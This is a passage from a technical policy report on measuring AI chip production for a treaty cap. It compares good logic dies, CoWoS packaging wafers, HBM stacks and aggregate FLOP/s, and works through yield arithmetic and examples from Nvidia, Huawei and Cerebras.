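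### What outsiders know about yields

Published yields are hard to compare because their definitions differ. Epoch AI's component estimates give a typical range of 50–85% for logic dies at advanced nodes, with lower values for larger dies. Epoch AI defines yield as the fraction of dies that pass testing, so its figures can include dies with some blocks switched off. For a wafer of H100-sized dies, the range corresponds to about 32 to 54 good dies. The Poisson calculation at 0.1 defects per cm² gives a yield of 44%, which is below Epoch AI's range, but the fault-tolerant version gives 67%, which is within it.

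A range this wide can cause large errors in converting units. One million good dies of the H100's size would take about 19,000 completed wafers at a yield of 85% and about 32,000 at 50%. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI gives the yields in its model low, median and high values, then draws many random combinations from those ranges. It estimates that the four designers' AI chips used 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but the share would be higher if the true yields were lower than it assumes.

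Du and colleagues use a similar method to estimate how many good chips a manufacturing budget will buy. They repeatedly draw the defect density and the clustering parameter at random from the range for each process, calculate the number of good chips, and report the probability of reaching a given number. With their ranges, a wafer of 814 mm² dies would yield 17 to 35 fully working dies on the 65 nm process and 43 to 50 on the 28 nm process. An H100 could not be made on either process, but the comparison shows how much more predictable the conversion from wafers to good dies becomes when a process is mature.

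Estimates for Chinese fabs are even less certain. Patel and colleagues assume lower yields for SMIC than for TSMC, Intel or Samsung, but they call these assumptions conservative and think SMIC will very likely exceed them. If it does, outsiders who rely on the assumptions would underestimate how many AI dies SMIC could make from a known number of wafers.

A declaration of good dies would replace these guesses with a number from the fab's own test records, but it could also reveal the fab's yield and defect density. A rival that learned a fab got 28 fully working H100-sized dies per wafer could divide by the 63 that fit on a wafer to get the yield, then solve the Poisson formula for the defect density, D0. It could then estimate the fab's yield on any other design made with the same process. A binned count reveals less, because the rival would also need to know how many defects the design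 can tolerate. To limit what rivals learn, states could declare only monthly totals of good dies to the other parties and show the matching wafer counts only to inspectors.

### When one wafer is one die

Cerebras makes a processor that takes up most of a wafer. Its current model, the WSE-3 Turbo, measures 46,225 mm² and has 900,000 cores, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*. Each wafer yields one die of this size, but the die-count formula gives −1.6 because its edge term assumes that dies are small compared with the wafer.

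The Poisson formula is no more useful. At 0.1 defects per cm², a chip of this size has 46 defects on average, and the chance of having none is about one in 10²⁰. If only defect-free dies counted as good, Cerebras would never make one. Manufacturers ordinarily discard defective dies, as Semiconductor Engineering explains, but Cerebras routes data and computation around the faulty regions. *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)*, an article on an earlier model, reports a yield of 100% by this method. The company at first included 1.5% spare cores and later said this was far more than it needed. A more recent company article, *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), claims only yields comparable to those of a chip the size of the H100. These are the manufacturer's own statements, but they fit the arithmetic, since 46 defects can disable only a tiny fraction of 900,000 cores.

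The harder problem is that a count of good dies understates the computing power of wafer-scale processors. A wafer of H100s might add 42 good dies to a national total, while a wafer-scale processor takes up a whole wafer and adds only one. Cerebras claims that its wafer-scale chip has 56 times the computing performance of Nvidia's B300, which contains two large dies. A state with a cap on good dies could therefore produce far more computing power by switching to wafer-scale processors.

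The word "die" is also ambiguous. SemiAnalysis describes the Cerebras processor as a 12 × 7 grid of 84 identical dies, each printed separately on the wafer, which Cerebras connects but does not cut apart. One state could reasonably declare the wafer as 84 dies and another as one die.

Declaring the total area of good dies would reduce this problem. A wafer-scale processor would count the same as about 57 H100 dies, because it has the same area. The measure would also handle Huawei's move to smaller dies. But it would not measure computing power, because some processes fit more transistors into each square millimetre than others. Epoch AI puts SMIC's leading process in mass production at 113 million transistors per mm², compared with roughly 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Declarations would therefore need to list area separately for each process,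 as they would for wafer starts.

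## What counts as one packaged accelerator?

The packaged accelerator is the most intuitive unit for a cap because it is the product that customers buy and install. However, the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers, and the amount of silicon in one package has been growing.

### From interposer wafer to package

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is the order of assembly. The plant starts with a 300 mm wafer that carries the wiring for many interposers. It attaches tested logic dies and HBM stacks at each interposer position, then saws the wafer into modules and mounts each module on a substrate, the small board that forms the base of the package. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, conventional packaging cannot achieve the density of connections that AI chips need.

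Much of the equipment on this line handles whole wafers, so a plant's capacity in wafers stays fairly steady when the product changes, while its capacity in packages does not. The industry therefore quotes CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. Adding these wafers to the ones a logic fab starts would give a meaningless total, because an interposer usually has wiring but no transistors.

The plant must also decide when to count a package. Epoch AI assumes that chips enter packaging about eight weeks before they ship, and it treats CoWoS capacity as used when they enter. A state could instead count packages when they pass their final test. The gap between the two dates may be widening. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times longer to test than the previous Hopper generation, which includes the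 H100. Their successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times longer. If only tested units counted, a state could stockpile assembled but untested accelerators without declaring them.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

The conversion from CoWoS wafers to accelerators is

packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packages per wafer is the number of complete interposers that fit on one wafer. Epoch AI estimates it by laying out a chip's logic dies and HBM stacks, allowing 11 × 11 mm for each stack, and counting how many interposers of the resulting size fit inside the wafer's usable area.

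The same method gives rough counts for a one-die and a two-die design. The H100's 814 mm² die is about 26 mm wide and 31 mm tall. With three memory stacks down each side, the components fill a rectangle of 48 × 33 mm. Adding 2 mm in each direction for gaps gives an interposer of 50 × 35 mm, or 1,750 mm².

Blackwell has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Each die is close to the reticle limit of 26 × 33 mm (858 mm²), the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. If the dies sit side by side with their long edges together, they form a block of 33 × 52 mm, with four stacks along each 52 mm side. With the same allowance, the interposer measures 57 × 54 mm, or about 3,080 mm².

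A regular grid on a wafer with a 3 mm unusable edge holds 28 of the smaller interposers or 16 of the larger, two-die ones. The formula for candidate dies gives only 23 and 10, because its edge correction is too large for rectangles this big. Making the larger interposer just 1 mm longer and wider would also reduce its count from 16 to 14. An agreement should therefore use the plant's actual layout instead of a formula.

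The table adds three interposer sizes from TSMC's plans, as given in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The table assumes these interposers are square.

| Interposer | Approximate size | Packages per 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|
| One die, H100 type | 50 × 35 mm | 28 |
| Two dies, Blackwell type | 57 × 54 mm | 16 |
| 5.5 reticles (in production in 2026) | 69 × 69 mm | 9 |
| 9.5 reticles (planned for 2027) | 90 × 90 mm | 5 |
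| 14 reticles (planned for 2028) | 110 × 110 mm | 2 |

A declaration of 10,000 CoWoS wafers could thus mean 280,000 H100-type packages, 160,000 Blackwell-type packages or 20,000 of the largest kind, before any losses.

Estimates of Nvidia's production are roughly consistent with these counts. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 and, in a separate analysis, that it sold 4.5 million chips that year, or about 12 per wafer. Nvidia also had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year, and export controls had left another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a version made for China, unsold. Including both gives 15 to 16 packages per wafer, and chips still in production would raise the figure further.

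### What a failed package wastes

Packaging yield is the share of packages started that come out working. Epoch AI gives 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version with a silicon interposer. Nvidia used CoWoS-S for Hopper, and AMD, Google and Amazon also use it. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, whose interposer contains small silicon bridges set in a moulded layer. Its yields were lower at first. A mask change fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S through 2025.

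The difference may have closed since then. TSMC claims a yield of over 98% for its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Tom's Hardware. That is the manufacturer's own number, and a plant's yield would be higher if it left out failures in final testing.

Packaging yield adds little uncertainty to a conversion between accelerators and CoWoS wafers. One million two-die accelerators need about 63,100 wafers at a yield of 99% and 65,800 at 95%, a difference of 4%. By contrast, confusing a one-die design with a two-die design changes the result by 75%.

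Failures are expensive, however, because the plant discards the logic dies and HBM stacks along with the package. If it starts one million Blackwell-type packages and 5% fail, it loses 100,000 good logic dies and 400,000 HBM stacks. A state that declared both good dies and packages would have to report this scrap, or the missing dies would look like diversion.

### Estimates of CoWoS capacity

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between:

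| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 |

Nenni's forum post *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives the same four ranges and marks its 2025 and 2026 values as estimates. Epoch AI also cites trade analysts for those two years, but none of the figures comes from a plant's records.

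DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, earlier forecast that TSMC would reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Most newer estimates are higher. In March 2026 Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, wrote that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. In June TrendForce (2026), another research firm, relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. In September TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cited Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at year-end, while the industry estimates in Tom's Hardware put 2026 capacity at just over 106,000.

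At 16 packages per wafer, the forecasts of 88,000 to 140,000 wafers a month correspond to 1.4 to 2.2 million two-die accelerators a month. Some of the spread must come from the forecasts being made on different dates, since TSMC kept expanding its plans, and some may come from comparing a year-end level with an average.

Tom's Hardware reports a 2027 target of 227,000 wafers a month. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, July 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000. TSMC has published only a growth rate. According to TrendForce, the company expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to at least a nineteenfold increase. If the 2027 target is right, capacity in 2022 was at most 12,000 wafers a month. That is consistent with the estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 a month for 2023, but a growth rate alone is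 not enough to confirm the capacity in any year.

Estimates also differ in whose plants they cover. The June estimate adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at outside packaging companies, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. National totals are even harder to calculate because a single package may be produced in more than one country. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona but flies the wafers to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for CoWoS in the United States, with production due to increase in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. If GlobalFoundries declared those interposer wafers and TSMC declared them again when it attached the chips, they would be counted twice.

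### Packages, dies and "GPUs"

Declaring finished packages avoids the conversion from wafers, but it only works if everyone agrees on what counts as one unit. Nvidia itself has changed how it counts. It named its main Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside, which together hold 144 logic dies.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said of Blackwell, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong." He said Nvidia would from then on count each die as a GPU, however it was packaged (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). Nvidia therefore named its next rack, Vera Rubin, the NVL144, although SemiAnalysis pointed out that it would still hold 72 packages.

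In January 2026 Nvidia reversed the change and renamed the rack NVL72. Dion Harris, a senior director at the company, said this was consistent with how it had talked about Blackwell, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). An Nvidia announcement from March 2026 also describes the rack as having 72 Rubin GPUs. A state that made 10,000 of these racks would declare 1.44 million GPUs under Huang's rule and 720,000 under the current one.

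The name NVL576 may have changed meaning as well. In 2025 Huang used it for a rack of Rubin Ultra chips with four dies in each package, so 576 GPUs meant 144 packages. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra systems of 576 and 1,152 GPUs and still called the smaller one NVL576. If Nvidia now counts each package as one GPU there too, an NVL576 has 576 packages, four times as many as before.

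An agreement should avoid the word "GPU" and define a package physically, for example as everything mounted on one substrate. US subsidy law already measures the capacity of packaging plants in packages per year, but an agreement that used this unit would also need to record what each package contains.

### Allowing for larger packages

A cap on packages gives designers a reason to put more silicon into each one. One million packages contain one million logic dies if they are H100s, two million if they are Blackwell or Rubin chips, and four million if they are Rubin Ultras. A single interposer in TSMC's plan for 2028 has room for 20 compute chiplets, each a vertical stack of dies.

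Larger packages also have drawbacks. At two packages per wafer, a million 14-reticle packages would need 500,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with about 36,000 for a million H100s. Each failure also destroys more silicon, and cooling becomes harder. But chip designers are already accepting these drawbacks for commercial reasons, so a cap would reinforce an existing trend.

A cap on CoWoS wafers would be less sensitive to package size. A Blackwell package has about 2.1 times the logic area of an H100, but fewer of the larger packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, so the logic area per wafer is only about 20% higher (roughly 27,500 mm² for the two-die design and 22,800 mm² for the one-die design).

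States could also keep packages as the unit and declare the number of logic dies in each. This would work for comparing the H100 with Blackwell, whose dies are similar in size. It would fail for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950, which both have two compute dies, because those of the 950 are 40% smaller. States would also need a rule on whether to count other kinds of die. Rubin moves its input and output circuits onto separate chiplets, according to Epoch AI, and a purported image of one version of the Ascend 950 seems to show similar dies beside the two compute dies. Depending on the rule, a state could declare two logic dies or more for the same package.

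Declaring the total logic area of each package is a better remedy, as it is for good dies. Confidentiality is less of a concern than with yields, since anyone who buys the chip can open it and measure the dies. The area must include every layer of stacked dies, because the footprint alone would leave out the upper ones. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic dies.

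Area is still a poor guide to computing power. The Ascend 950 has about 800 mm² of compute dies, nearly the same as the H100, but its 950DT version has roughly half the H100's performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has 6.75 times the 4-bit performance of the 950 with about 2.1 times the area. A cap on total logic area would remove the incentive to build larger packages, but a state with better designs and a denser process would still get much more computing power from its allowance.

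### Packaging without a wafer

CoWoS wafers work as a unit only while manufacturers build interposers on round wafers, which two newer methods don't do. The first uses rectangular panels, and TSMC's version is called CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"). Large packages waste much of a round wafer. In the calculations above, both the one-die and the two-die design use about 70% of its area. An analyst at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research estimates that packages use under 70% of a wafer's area and over 90% of a panel's, according to *台積電攻CoPoS先進封裝 玻璃核心基板量產良率成關鍵*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網.

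TSMC plans to start with panels of 310 × 310 mm. One panel has 1.36 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, but with the same 3 mm edge it would hold 48 H100-type interposers instead of 28, or 25 of the Blackwell type instead of 16. Converting by area, as the OECD does for wafers, would therefore understate how many packages a panel line can make. Panels also come in several sizes. Among Taiwanese companies, Powertech is preparing panels of up to 510 × 515 mm, the largest of which could hold 72 Blackwell-type packages, and ASE plans to introduce its own large-panel line from early 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *國際半導體展 聚焦CoPoS和面板級封裝量產進展*.

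None of this affected AI chip output much in 2026. In June, *Global suppliers race accelerates* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first demonstration equipment for CoPoS was in place at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that the company was still building its pilot line and that the technology and its yields needed about another year to mature (聯合新聞網, *台積電CoPoS進度曝光*). Analysts expect trial production in 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Powertech reportedly aims for mid-2027, with AMD and Broadcom among the customers that have reserved capacity.

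The second method replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges. Intel's EMIB-T embeds them in the package's substrate, beneath the places where neighbouring chips need dense connections. A plant that used only this method could truthfully declare zero CoWoS wafers however many accelerators it made. CoWoS-L also contains bridges, but its interposers still fill a wafer. Bridge packaging was attracting customers in 2026 because CoWoS was in short supply, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Asked about competition from Intel that July, Wei called TSMC's CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

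Taiwanese analysts have tried to keep the old unit by converting Intel's capacity into CoWoS wafers. TecnoAndroid cites their estimates of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The result depends on the package size the analyst assumes. A bridge line that can make 320,000 packages a month would equal 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month if each wafer held 16 packages, but about 11,400 if each held 28. States could avoid this problem by declaring how many packages of a named design each packaging line could finish in a year, whatever its method.

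## Can stacks of high-bandwidth memory stand for AI chip output?

An H100, a Blackwell chip and Huawei's Ascend 910C come from different packaging lines, but each needs several HBM stacks. A count of stacks would not depend on whether a plant packages its chips on wafers, on panels or with silicon bridges.

Few companies would have to declare their output. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the established makers, and the main newcomer is CXMT, China's leading memory maker. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT had 1% of the world's HBM wafer supply in 2025 and will have 12% in 2028. HBM is also too expensive to be used much outside AI accelerators and similar high-performance processors. In a presentation on the memory market, Webb (2025) put its price per bit at about six times that of DDR, the ordinary memory in computers. Four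 US chip designers take about 90% of the HBM supply, so a count of stacks would include few products unrelated to AI.

HBM can also limit how many accelerators a country finishes. In their 2025 study of Huawei, Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could make more Ascend dies than Huawei had memory for. They point out that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

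### From memory wafers to stacks

A stack starts as wafers of DRAM, the type of memory also used in DDR. The manufacturer etches holes through the dies, fills them with metal to carry power and signals vertically, and grinds the wafers thin. It then bonds 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die, which passes signals in and out of the stack.

One faulty die or bond can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability *y*, a stack of *n* memory dies survives with probability

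stack yield = yⁿ

| Success rate per layer | 8-high stack | 12-high stack | 16-high stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) uses the same formula and also gets 92% for eight layers at 99% yield per layer. It gives 87% for twelve layers, although the formula produces 89%. It says real yields fall faster than the formula predicts as stacks grow, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a failure higher in the stack.

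The formula covers only the stacking, because manufacturers test the memory dies first and stack those that pass. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies pass and that 70% of its 8-high stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. If CXMT stacked untested dies, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain eight good dies.

The conversion from memory wafers to stacks is therefore

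stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ n × stack yield

The die-count formula gives about 520 dies per wafer if each die measures 11 × 11 mm, the area Epoch AI allows for each stack. Patel and colleagues give a memory density for SK Hynix's HBM3 that implies a smaller die, 100 mm² for 16 gigabits, or 640 per wafer. The table uses the lower count.

| Manufacturer | Good dies per wafer | 8-high stacks per wafer | 12-high stacks per wafer |
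|---|---|---|---|
| Mature (85% die yield, 99% per layer) | 442 | 51 | 33 |
| CXMT (35% die yield, 70% for 8-high stacks) | 182 | 16 | 9 |

The first row is optimistic because 85% is a mature yield for ordinary DRAM, and HBM dies are larger and harder to make. The last figure assumes that CXMT's success rate per layer, about 95.6%, would hold in a taller stack. Even so, a declaration of 10,000 HBM wafers could mean from 90,000 to 510,000 stacks.

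Timing adds further error when annual output is estimated from wafer capacity. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. A full year at 30,000 would give about 5.8 million 8-high stacks. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as a year-end rate and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. These assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four, which would correspond to about 1.4 million stacks. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 2 million.

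Memory makers could also convert more of their ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. CXMT will have about 350,000 wafers a month of total capacity by the end of 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. The main obstacle is equipment for the vertical connections, so the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers that equipment can process. A state declaring HBM capacity should use the same measure, because its total DRAM capacity would greatly overstate how many stacks it could make at short notice.

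### Stacks, gigabytes and bandwidth

The amount of memory in a stack varies both between and within generations. The first generation held 1 GB in four layers and moved 128 GB of data per second, according to The Next Platform's *We Can’t Get Enough HBM, Or Stack It Up High Enough*. A 16-high stack of the more recent HBM3E holds 48 GB. The HBM4 standard was to allow 4 to 16 layers of 24 or 32 gigabits each, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*. An HBM4 stack could therefore hold from 12 GB to 64 GB.

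A state could instead declare the total capacity of its stacks in gigabytes, or their total bandwidth, the rate at which they can supply data to the processor. Stacks and gigabytes already give different results for the same Nvidia chips:

| | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active stacks | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Capacity | 80 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Stacks relative to H100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Capacity relative to H100 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

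Memory bandwidth rises about 2.7 times, from 3 TB/s for the H100, as given by Patel and colleagues, to 8 TB/s for the B300. The H200's 141 GB is consistent with six 24 GB stacks with a little capacity held back.

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 and so has the same peak rate of calculation, but a cap in gigabytes would count it as 1.8 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 950DT comes with 96 GB or 144 GB of memory. Epoch AI thinks both versions have four stacks, with eight layers each in the smaller version and twelve in the larger, and Huawei lists a bandwidth of 4 TB/s for both. A cap in stacks or bandwidth would count the two versions equally, while a cap in gigabytes would count the larger one as 1.5 times the smaller.

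Bandwidth is arguably the most useful memory measure for an AI chip. When a language model generates text, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so it often waits for data. Patel and colleagues describe most of this work as limited by bandwidth. But an agreement that limits training by the number of operations, as Scher and colleagues propose, needs a measure of how much calculation chips can do.

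Epoch AI calculates total bandwidth by multiplying each chip's shipments by its specified bandwidth. Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together, so Epoch AI had to estimate how quickly the H200 replaced the H100. It puts the H200's share at about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. With those shares, the average memory capacity of the combined category rose from 83 GB to 132 GB per chip. A declaration would have to list the two models separately to show that change.

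The choice of measure also affects comparisons between countries. Epoch AI estimates how many times more Nvidia will produce than Huawei could if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM:

| Measure | Nvidia's lead in 2026 | Nvidia's lead in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM capacity | 73× | 11× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |
| Peak computing performance | nearly 200× | about 100× |

Huawei would close its gap with Nvidia faster in gigabytes of memory than in computing performance, where the gap would only halve. This is because Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing performance as Huawei in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. Designers can also change that ratio when memory runs short. Early reports gave Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra 1 TB of memory, but the company has since explored versions with as little as 192 GB. A cap in gigabytes would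 give designers a strong reason to make similar cuts.

### Why a treaty could not count in dollars

Epoch AI measures the world's HBM supply in US dollars to match published estimates of the size of the market. It divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share to get the size of the whole market, then compares the result with Micron's annual figures of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. To express demand in the same unit, it calculates

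HBM value = chips × GB per chip × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Measuring memory in dollars works for estimating how much of the market each company used. It would not work for a production limit, because prices can change much faster than production. Wang and colleagues report that CXMT shipped 11% more memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57%. Together, these increases would have raised the value of its sales by about 74%. Nearly all of this memory was ordinary DRAM, but a dollar cap on HBM would have the same weakness.

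Falling prices would loosen the cap. Webb models costs falling by 15% a year for two years within each HBM generation. If prices followed, a fixed budget would buy 38% more memory after two years. Epoch AI notes that component costs also vary by contract and supplier. A company that made both memory and accelerators could record the memory at whatever internal price suited it.

### Accelerators that use no HBM

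All three physical measures miss accelerators that use another type of memory, and these may make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million accelerators that year:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | HBM stacks per chip | HBM stacks in finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 8 | 3.4 million |
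| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 4 | 1.0 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4 | 0.3 million |

The 910C would make up 29% of the chips but use 73% of the stacks. The 950PR would use none of the stacks but provide roughly two-fifths of the computing performance. This share is based on Epoch AI's ratings of 880,000 H100-equivalents for the whole output and about half an H100 for each Ascend 950.

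The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C (128 GB) but half the bandwidth. Epoch AI infers that it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules appear to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei has not confirmed the type of memory, and Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid product instead. The figure of 750,000 also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not from a count of finished chips.

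Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt. Prefill needs more calculation for each byte of data than generating the answer does, so slower memory reduces performance less. But in 2025, Patel and colleagues called slower memory unsuitable for training leading language models with reinforcement learning and for running them at large scale. They forecast that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 750,000 chips with HBM is consistent with that forecast, but including the 950PR doubles its total.

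Other companies also sell accelerators without HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, and has nearly the same 4-bit performance and bandwidth as the 950PR. Epoch AI suspects that US AI companies may use it for prefill too. Cerebras and Groq build fast memory called SRAM into the processor. SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit, which limits how much fits on a chip. Even so, a wafer-scale processor from Cerebras has large computing performance and would add nothing to a national total of HBM stacks.

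HBM will probably remain the normal choice for the most powerful accelerators, and Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further move away from it. But those plans depend on Huawei being able to buy or make the stacks it needs, which would not hold under a treaty cap. The 950PR suggests that a designer short of HBM will use the next best memory and accept a chip with a narrower range of uses.

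An agreement could respond by counting all memory attached to accelerators. By Epoch AI's estimates, that would add 96 million GB from the 950PR to about 86 million GB of HBM. It would also include LPDDR from factories that mostly supply phones, so the count could no longer start at the memory plant. The agreement would also need to define HBM carefully, because Huawei and CXMT plan custom versions outside the industry's standards. A physical definition, such as memory dies stacked and connected vertically for use beside or on top of a processor, would cover those versions.

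### Stacks bought in one year and used in another

The largest known stockpile of HBM dates from late 2024. On 2 December, the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and that China acquired 13 million in total. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes a figure of 11.7 million to SemiAnalysis, the firm that published the 13 million estimate.

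In the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of the world's HBM supply to the four US chip designers it tracks, a gap it calls consistent with reports of Chinese stockpiling. The percentage alone is weak evidence, because the unattributed share was already between about 32% and 36% for much of that year. The dollar amounts are stronger evidence, since Epoch AI's market estimates imply that unattributed HBM rose from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to nearly $2.9 billion in the fourth. Some of that could still be purchases by other designers or errors in the model, and Epoch AI warns that its quarterly remainders are less reliable than its annual ones.

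The stacks then went into chips over the next two years. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB each. It calculates that Huawei used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026:

(2.8 million stacks × 80% packaging yield) ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 280,000 chips

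Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpile that year. The smuggling estimate is speculative, since Epoch AI infers it from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors. But the stockpile alone would let Huawei make more chips in 2026 than that year's supply of Chinese HBM would.

Ordinary companies also hold stocks of HBM. Epoch AI's median assumptions imply that Nvidia had about $1.4 billion of it waiting for assembly in January 2026, around an eighth of the world's supply in the previous quarter.

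A stack can return to inventory after packaging. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that firms in China were removing HBM from imported chip packages to reuse it. An account that wrote off each stack once it was packaged would omit these recovered stacks. The account would therefore need an entry for them, and its opening inventory would have to include loose stacks.

### A ceiling for each model

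These problems rule out HBM as the main unit. A cap on stacks would reward taller stacks, a cap on gigabytes would reward processors with less memory, and neither would limit the 950PR. HBM is more useful for checking a declaration of finished accelerators, because each model that uses it needs a known number of stacks.

Suppose a state declares 500,000 B300s and a packaging yield of 95%. Its plants must have used about 4.2 million stacks. If its memory makers, imports and opening stock could have supplied 6 million, inspectors should be able to find the other 1.8 million in storage, exports or scrap. If they cannot, the missing stacks would be enough for about 214,000 more B300s at the same yield.

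Inspectors would need to know the chip model to make this check, because the same 1.8 million stacks would be enough for about 428,000 chips with four stacks each, such as the Ascend 950DT. Even a balanced account of stacks would not cover accelerators without HBM, so the state would have to declare those separately and inspectors would have to verify them from logic dies and packaging records.

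## How is output stated in aggregate FLOP/s, and what changes the figure?

A declaration that lists finished accelerators by model already contains half of what a total in FLOP/s requires. The total is

aggregate FLOP/s = Σ (units made of each model × peak rate of that model)

where Σ means adding up the results for all models. The peak rate comes from the chip's design, and is the number of operations the chip would perform each second if all its arithmetic circuits were busy. Designers can truthfully quote several peak rates for the same chip, so an agreement would need to say which one to use.

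The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits a single training run to 10²⁴ operations. At peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, a million H100s would perform that many in about 17 minutes. The 16 H100s that an owner could keep outside monitored facilities would need two years.

### Total processing performance

US export law has changed its unit of computing performance more than once. Until 2006 it used a formula that gave results in millions of theoretical operations per second. The government dropped that formula because it had not kept up with computer architecture, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It gave similar ratings to cheap off-the-shelf systems and specialised machines of much greater military value.

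The AI chip controls of October 2022 ran into a different problem. They multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation, but did not define "operation". Exporters complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency, which runs US export controls, agreed that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

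TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the formula includes a 2 because chip datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The chip's TPP is the total for all its processing units.

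Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. The TPP is nearly the same either way:

- 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,830
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830

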